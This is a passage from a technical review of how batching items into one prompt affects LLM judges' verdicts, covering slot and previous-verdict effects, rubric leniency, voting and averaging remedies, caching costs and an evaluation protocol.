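To test what the earlier verdicts contribute, Xie and Alanwar stopped a judge just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item in slot 13 or 25. They then edited the text so far and measured how the probabilities for that verdict changed, using 200 items per task.

| Edit | Decisions changed, harm and short answers |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, texts kept | 7–23% |
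| Neighbours' texts from another batch, verdicts kept | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Judge's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the judge gave to the same items alone | 2–12% |
| Every earlier verdict one level lower, where possible | 8–54% |

Both the texts and the verdicts affect the judge's decisions, but their effects are not additive. In seven of the ten combinations of judge and task, replacing both changed fewer decisions than replacing either one alone. When only one is replaced, the verdicts no longer match the texts, and this mismatch may itself change decisions, so the first two rows may overstate how much each matters in a normal batch.

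An earlier test by Xie and Alanwar shows that the other texts in a prompt can affect a judge's decisions even without any earlier verdicts. The commercial moderation model they tested answers separately for each comment, but all the comments share one context. Grouping comments into batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions on two sets of Chinese comments, while rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

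### Dependence on the previous verdict

The table of edits counts changes in both directions, so it does not show whether a lenient verdict makes the next one more or less lenient, but Li and Ding's data do. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate for research proposals was 6.4 points lower right after an acceptance than right after a rejection (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9), and the gap appeared throughout the batch. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to reach the opposite of their previous verdict.

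The gap understates how strongly each verdict depends on the last. Gemini was more lenient in some batches than in others, which hides part of the dependence, just as drift can with human graders. Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that corrects for this. In that model, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance by Gemini after a rejection has a 37% chance after an acceptance.

For Claude, the chance falls from 50% after a run of rejections to 26% after one acceptance. The two verdicts before that also affect its decision, so the chance is 15% after three acceptances in a row.

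As with the asylum judges, the cause is uncertain. The model includes the previous verdict but not the quality of the previous proposal, so the effect could be a reaction to the verdict itself or a contrast with a good proposal.

The statistical model treats the first proposal in a batch as if it followed a rejection, then adds a first-position term. For Claude, this term is the large advantage mentioned earlier. For Gemini, it is −0.53, the same as the effect of a previous acceptance, so Gemini judges the first proposal about as strictly as one that follows an acceptance.

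Li and Ding calculated how this would affect six equally good proposals, using a version of the model in which only the latest verdict matters. Claude would accept the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and each of the others 51% to 54%. The second does worst because it nearly always follows an acceptance. Although the judge's standards stay the same throughout, a tester who compared the first two slots would see a drop of 49 percentage points, and one who started at the second slot would see a small rise.

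### Leniency along a rubric

A batch can also consist of many criteria for one piece of work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. One criterion might be that the answer warns of the side effects of iron supplements. The judge wrote an explanation and "true" or "false" for each criterion, with the criteria either in separate calls or all in one call.

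A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three stronger models. Batching reduced accuracy in seven of eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. Qwen2.5-3B, a small and old judge, became more lenient. It gave credit for more of an answer's strengths but also gave undeserved credit more often. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues then divided each rubric into fifths and compared how often the judge wrote "true" with and without batching. For Qwen2.5-3B, batching raised the share of "true" verdicts in every fifth, but much more in the early and middle ones than near the end. If the judge had grown more careless and lenient as it went on, the increase should have been largest near the end.

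However, the criteria stayed in their original order, so their position is confounded with their content. If the rubrics list essential points first and common faults last, batching may affect the two kinds differently regardless of position. For a criterion that describes a fault, "true" is also the harsh verdict. Shuffling the criteria would separate the effects of position and content.

The small judge also seemed to have more trouble telling answers apart when it graded them in batches. In one training run on science questions, 32.5% of answer pairs had identical total scores with separate calls, compared with 57.0% with batches. In another run, the shares were 26.3% and 63.6%. This resembles the survey respondents who rate everything the same. But the judge's scores were also used to train the model that wrote the answers, so the answers may have differed between the two methods.

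### Is there a steady drift?

None of these five papers reports whether judges become steadily harsher, more lenient or less accurate as they move through a randomly ordered batch, though each measured something close to it.

| Study | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar | How much decisions vary with the slot | Average severity and accuracy in each slot |
| Li and Ding | Effects of being first and of earlier verdicts | A term for a trend along the batch |
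| Zhang and colleagues | Share of "true" verdicts in each fifth of the rubric | Shuffled criteria, and accuracy by position |
| Pipal and colleagues | Accuracy in each fifth of the batch | The results, which are only in the replication files |
| Hida and colleagues | Changes between single papers and batches | A research question about position |

The small slot effect that Xie and Alanwar found does not rule out a large drift. If the chance of a "harmful" verdict on a comment changes linearly by R over 25 slots, the slot adds about 0.18 × R² to the chance that two random batches disagree on that comment. Suppose 40% of comments are borderline and their chance of a "harmful" verdict falls linearly from 100% in slot 1 to 50% in slot 25, while verdicts on the other comments never change. The judge would then flag 20 percentage points fewer comments in the last slot than in the first. Two random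 batches would disagree on 15% of comments, and the slot would account for 0.4 × 0.18 × 0.5², or 1.8 percentage points, of that. The 15% and 1.8-point figures are close to those for Qwen3-8B.

The same figures could come from a judge with no overall drift. If half of the borderline comments became less likely to get a "harmful" verdict in later slots and the other half became more likely, the slot would affect individual verdicts just as much, but the average would stay level. Plotting the share of comments flagged in each slot would distinguish the two cases.

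Li and Ding tested their model on 100 new batches. They counted how often each verdict followed an acceptance or a rejection one, two or three places earlier, and 34 of the 36 frequencies fell within the predicted range. They report that this check detected no drift, but it was poorly suited to detecting drift because the frequencies were totals over the whole batch, and a decline in both the old and the new batches would already have influenced the fitted model.

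Their original data could allow a better test. Over the 200 original batches, each judge gave 2,000 verdicts in positions 2 to 11 and another 2,000 in positions 21 to 30, with the proposals in random order. Comparing the two acceptance rates would probably detect a change of about 4 percentage points or more. It would show only whether the judge became stricter or more lenient, because accuracy can't be measured when the proposals have no correct verdicts.

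## Tests of remedies for batched grading and answering

If a verdict depends on an item's position in the batch and the items around it, an evaluator can grade the item several times in different arrangements and combine the results. Other remedies change which items share a prompt or give each item its own prompt. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies against batch effects in general, not against fatigue.

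### Voting over reordered batches

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same batch of questions in several random orders and took the most common answer to each. One question was whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament. The model answered yes when the question was in slots 1, 6 and 12 and no when it was in slots 4 and 8, so the most common answer, yes, was correct.

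The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-4 got 90.6% right with one question per prompt.

| Orders in the vote | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 82.8 |
| 9 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 86.3 |

Voting recovered about three quarters of the large loss in batches of 64. The changes in smaller batches amount to a few questions and could be due to chance.

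A vote helps only on items that the model gets right in most orders. A vote over nine orders is right about 90% of the time if the model is right in 70% of orders, but only 27% of the time if it is right in 40%. Lin and colleagues noticed this on hard questions, where wrong answers accumulated and extra rounds did not always help. Shuffling gives every item a mix of early and late slots, but the vote corrects fatigue errors in late slots only if the model is right in most of the slots the item lands in.

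Without a cache, nine rounds can use more input tokens than asking each question separately. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model label each answer "confident" or "not confident", and removed a question once it had received the same confident answer twice in a row. About 80% of answers were settled within two rounds. On three tasks, with batches of 32 and at most five rounds, GPT-4 used 19% to 31% of the input tokens that separate prompts needed, and its accuracy changed by −0.4 to +1.2 points.

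### Why votes converge slowly

A majority vote over several item orders can restore average accuracy while individual verdicts still depend on the batch. Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the same 2,000 items into batches twice, had their five smaller judges grade every batch in nine orders, and compared the majority votes from the two divisions. Voting over three orders reduced the number of decisions that differed between the divisions to 71–76% of the number with a single order, voting over five reduced it to 60–69%, and voting over nine reduced it to 52–60%. For Qwen3-8B's harm ratings, the share of decisions that differed fell from 14.1% with one order to 7.6% with nine.

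Part of the reason is that, in the threshold model described earlier, the number of changed decisions depends on how far the context typically moves an item's score. Averaging nine scores cuts the variance to a ninth but the typical movement only to a third, so even a perfect average over nine orders would leave about a third of the changes.

A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and an item scores −0.1, −0.1 and +1.0 in three orders. The average is about +0.27, which gives "yes", but the vote is two to one for "no". In Xie and Alanwar's model, voting instead of averaging raises the share of changes left after nine orders from 34–37% to 42–45%.

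The rest of the gap comes from which items share the prompt, and reordering a batch doesn't change that. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with unlimited orders, 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between the two divisions. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting votes made little difference, and 49–60% of the changes remained after nine orders.

### Voting over different batches

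Grouping each item with different items in each round removes this last problem. Xie and Alanwar placed every item in fifteen random batches and took a majority vote. The vote still differed from the judge's decision on the item alone for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Using fifteen batches took fifteen times the work but removed only about a fifth of the disagreement, and most of that gain had come by the ninth batch.

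Adding more votes makes the marks more consistent but cannot remove the remaining disagreement with single-item marks. The votes converge on the judge's usual verdict in batches, which may differ from its verdict on the item alone. Suppose a judge marks an answer correct when grading it alone, but only partly correct in 70% of batches. The mark from a single batch then differs from the single-item mark 70% of the time, and the majority vote over fifteen batches differs 95% of the time.

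Some of the difference between batched and individual grading is a change in overall severity, which an evaluator can correct by moving the threshold. Gemma 4 E4B flags far fewer comments as harmful in batches than when it grades them one at a time. When Xie and Alanwar set its threshold so that it flagged the same number both ways, the disagreement after fifteen batches fell from 17.8% to 8.9%. Averaged over all judges and tasks, the same correction reduced disagreement only from 12.6% to 10.4%.

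Xie and Alanwar caution against treating single-item grades as ground truth. After the correction, a judge's single-item decisions differed from a vote over thirteen batches about as often as the decisions from one further batch did (10.4% and 11.0%). Having no neighbours therefore affects a decision about as much as having any particular set of them. Where the single-item decision disagreed with a fifteen-batch vote, the vote matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of judge and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four. Grading items alone prevents one student's answer from affecting another's mark, but does not necessarily make the marks more accurate.

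### Averaging over random orders

Evaluators who want a ranking or a comparison often shuffle the items, run many batches and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding proved that this finds the best item, given enough batches, if its lead over the second best is large enough. Their proof uses the version of their model in which only the latest verdict matters. If b is the size of the effect of the previous verdict on the log-odds, and n is the number of items in the batch, a sufficient lead in the chance of acceptance is

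b / (n × (1 − tanh(b/4))²).

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, b is 0.529, so a lead of about 2.3 percentage points is enough for averaging to work in a batch of 30. For Claude Haiku 4.5, b is 1.055, and the sufficient lead is about 6.4 points. Averaging may also work with smaller leads, but the proof does not cover them.

Comparing two groups of items is less safe. Suppose both proposals in group X have log-odds of acceptance of 1, while those in group Y have −1 and 3. Average quality is 1 in both groups, but the average chance of acceptance is 73% in X and 61% in Y, where the two proposals have chances of 27% and 95%. Y's proposals are equally far from 1 in log-odds, but the weaker one's chance is 46 points below 73% and the stronger one's is only 22 points above, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%. When most proposals fail, the curve bends the other way and the more varied group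 looks better, as in the earlier example with this method.

Apart from smaller terms, Li and Ding show that the gap between the two averages approaches

slope × difference in average quality + ½ × curvature × difference in variance,

where slope and curvature describe how the chance of acceptance changes with quality. Neither term depends on the number of batches. Buying more runs shrinks the random error around the gap but not the gap itself, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a false difference. In simulations with two groups of equal average quality, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150.

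### What balanced orders and a fitted model improve

A Williams square, which balances slots and immediate neighbours, can make the average more precise without adding batches. Li and Ding simulated a judge with Claude Haiku 4.5's order effects choosing the best of six similar items. With 18 batches, averaging identified the best item 48.1% of the time with random orders and 51.2% with Williams squares. The squares did not help with Gemini's order effects, which make all six slots nearly equal. The benefit also shrinks as batches get longer, because most of the unevenness is in the first slot. Williams squares do not remove the bias in group comparisons, because unbalanced orders do not cause it.

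The alternative is to fit the statistical model to the verdicts and compare the estimated qualities. With ordinary shuffling and the same 18 batches, this picked the best item 50.9% of the time, nearly as large a gain as the square gave. In the simulated group comparisons, one version of the model-based test kept the false alarm rate between 3.8% and 5.5%. Another version, which resamples whole batches, had a rate of 18.2% with 30 batches. When each simulated verdict depended on the previous three but the fitted model allowed for only one, the rate was 24.5% with 30 batches and about 6% with 90 or more. An evaluator who uses resampling should therefore collect far more than 30 batches.

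Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data. Two statistical techniques had each picked out related pairs of terms from statistics papers. Three judges decided, in 160 shuffled batches, whether each of 30 pairs was a meaningful association. Human evaluation in an earlier paper had favoured the newer technique.

| Judge | Average of verdicts | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Newer technique better | Newer technique better |
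| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Newer technique better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older technique better | No clear difference |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the fitted model reached the same confidence with about half as many batches. But the human verdict comes from the paper that introduced the newer technique, and Li co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent evidence. The estimates also depend on an assumption about extreme values, because for 60% of the pairs Gemini gave the same verdict in every batch, and the data alone do not determine the log-odds for those pairs.

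### Grouping questions by the reasoning they need

Voting and averaging accept the batch and repair its results. Li and colleagues instead changed the batches, using their finding that questions with short reasoning survive in large batches while those with long reasoning fail. For each question and each of five batch sizes (1, 3, 6, 10 and 20), they calculated

expected change in accuracy + λ × share of output tokens saved,

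and chose the size with the highest total. The number λ sets how much accuracy a saving is worth. They raised it as far as they could while keeping the expected loss over the whole dataset to about half a percentage point.

Suppose λ is 0.1, so that saving every token would be worth 10 points of accuracy. With the typical shortening of reasoning described earlier, a batch of six saves 62% of the tokens, worth 6.2 points, and a batch of twenty saves 80%, worth 8 points. A question that loses no accuracy in a batch of six and 5 points in a batch of twenty scores 6.2 in the smaller batch and 3 in the larger, so it goes into a batch of six. A question that loses more than 8 points in every batch gets its own prompt.

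On average, this saved 43% of output tokens on seven datasets, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The average excludes an eighth dataset, of AIME problems, because nearly every problem had to be asked on its own. Choosing the batch sizes this way requires knowing how each question fares in batches, which takes repeated runs and an answer key, so Li and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate this from the question's text. The table shows the tokens saved and the change in accuracy compared with separate prompts, averaged over seven open-weight models, with Claude Opus 5 added for the science questions.

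| Questions | Random batches of six | Measured need | Predicted need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 61%, −10.5 points | 33%, +0.2 points | 9%, −0.5 points |
| Competition maths | 42%, −5.7 points | 10%, −0.2 points | 4%, −0.2 points |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 68%, −7.5 points | 52%, −0.2 points | 6%, −0.1 points |

Across all datasets, predicted need saved 31% of tokens and lowered accuracy by at most half a point on any single dataset. Most of that saving came from datasets not shown in the table. The predictor worked best on short, plain questions such as integrals and one-word facts.

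For Claude Opus 5, batching by measured need cut output tokens by 24% and lowered the score on the science questions by 0.4 points. Batching by predicted need saved almost no tokens and lowered the score by 2 points. Measuring need is worthwhile only if someone will ask the same model the same questions many times, since questions that fail in batches with one model often don't fail with another. To train the predictor, Li and colleagues ran each training question ten times at each of four batch sizes, which uses far more tokens than one round of batching saves.

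An evaluator could also group items by topic. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a model reviews its answers to several questions together. This improved performance over separate review on all six datasets tested, by a relative average of 3.87%, and grouping similar questions helped further. *Batch Prompting* (2023) had less success with grouping similar or diverse items, and suggests that mistakes on the first items may have spread to the rest. Comparing items can therefore help on some tasks, but a grader who wants independent marks has reason to avoid it.

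### One item per prompt

Giving each item its own prompt removes the effects of its slot, its neighbours and earlier verdicts. People who run open-weight models themselves can get the same result inside a batch with a mask that blocks attention between items. Xie and Alanwar point out that each verdict must also be based only on its own item, and that labels and position numbers must not reveal the slot.

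Caching greatly reduces the cost of separate prompts, which is the main objection to them. Suppose the shared instructions are 2,000 tokens, each of the 25 items in a batch is 200 tokens, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost per item, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no cache | 2,000 + 200 | 2,200 |
| Alone, cached instructions | 0.1 × 2,000 + 200 | 400 |
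| Batch, no cache | 2,000 / 25 + 200 | 280 |
| Batch, cached instructions | 0.1 × 2,000 / 25 + 200 | 208 |
| Batch, cached, vote over three orders | 3 × 208 | 624 |
| Batch, cached, vote over nine orders | 9 × 208 | 1,872 |

A single batch with a cache costs about half as much as separate prompts. But voting over even two orders costs 416 tokens per item, slightly more than grading each item alone. Voting saves money only when items are much shorter than the instructions. With 2,000 shared tokens, voting over three orders is cheaper than separate prompts if each item has fewer than 88 tokens.

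These figures leave out the cost of storing the instructions. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models, and requires at least 1,024 shared tokens. For a small job of 25 items, storing the instructions once at 1.25 times the normal price raises the average cost of a separate prompt from 400 tokens to 492. The shared text, including the question to the judge, must come before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the question last, so they would need reordering.

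The discount does not always apply. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, quotes a notice that cached input on GPT-5.6 still gets 90% off. But in another thread, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a user reports tests from July 2026 in which prompts with the same long opening and different endings never got the discount. The system stored the whole prompt again each time, which would raise the cost in the example from 400 tokens per item to 2,750. An evaluator should check the number of cached tokens in the first few replies before sending thousands of requests.

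For judges that reason before answering, batching can save more on output than on input. In random batches of six, Claude Opus 5 wrote 125 fewer tokens per science question than when it answered each question separately. If output costs five times as much as input, as it did for the old Claude Haiku 3, that saves the equivalent of 625 input tokens per question, more than the entire input of a separate prompt in the example. However, the saving comes from shorter reasoning, which also makes batches risky on hard questions.

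### A protocol for evaluators who must batch

1. Take about 400 items and grade each one alone, then in two different sets of random batches. Also repeat one set with a harmless change of wording. Count the decisions that differ in each comparison, which requires no human labels. If new batches change hardly more decisions than new wording does, batching is probably safe for this task.
2. Try several batch sizes, and compare accuracy on labelled items with accuracy on the same items alone, not just between slots.
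3. In the full run, draw the members of each batch at random and shuffle every batch separately. Save the slot, the neighbours and the order with each verdict.
4. Ask for one verdict per item, tied to an identification number. Grade any missing items again on their own.
5. Put some items with known answers in an early slot of one batch and a late slot of another. Plot accuracy and the average verdict for every slot.
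6. Grade the kinds of item that changed most in step 1 on their own, along with any item whose result matters to a particular person. In the cost example, grading a fifth of the items again in this way brings the average to 208 + 0.2 × 400 = 288 tokens per item.
7. To compare groups, fit a model with terms for the item, the previous verdicts, the first slot, the batch and a trend along the batch. Treat whole batches, not single verdicts, as the independent units.
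8. Report the batch size, the accuracy in each slot and the rates of changed decisions from step 1 next to the overall score.
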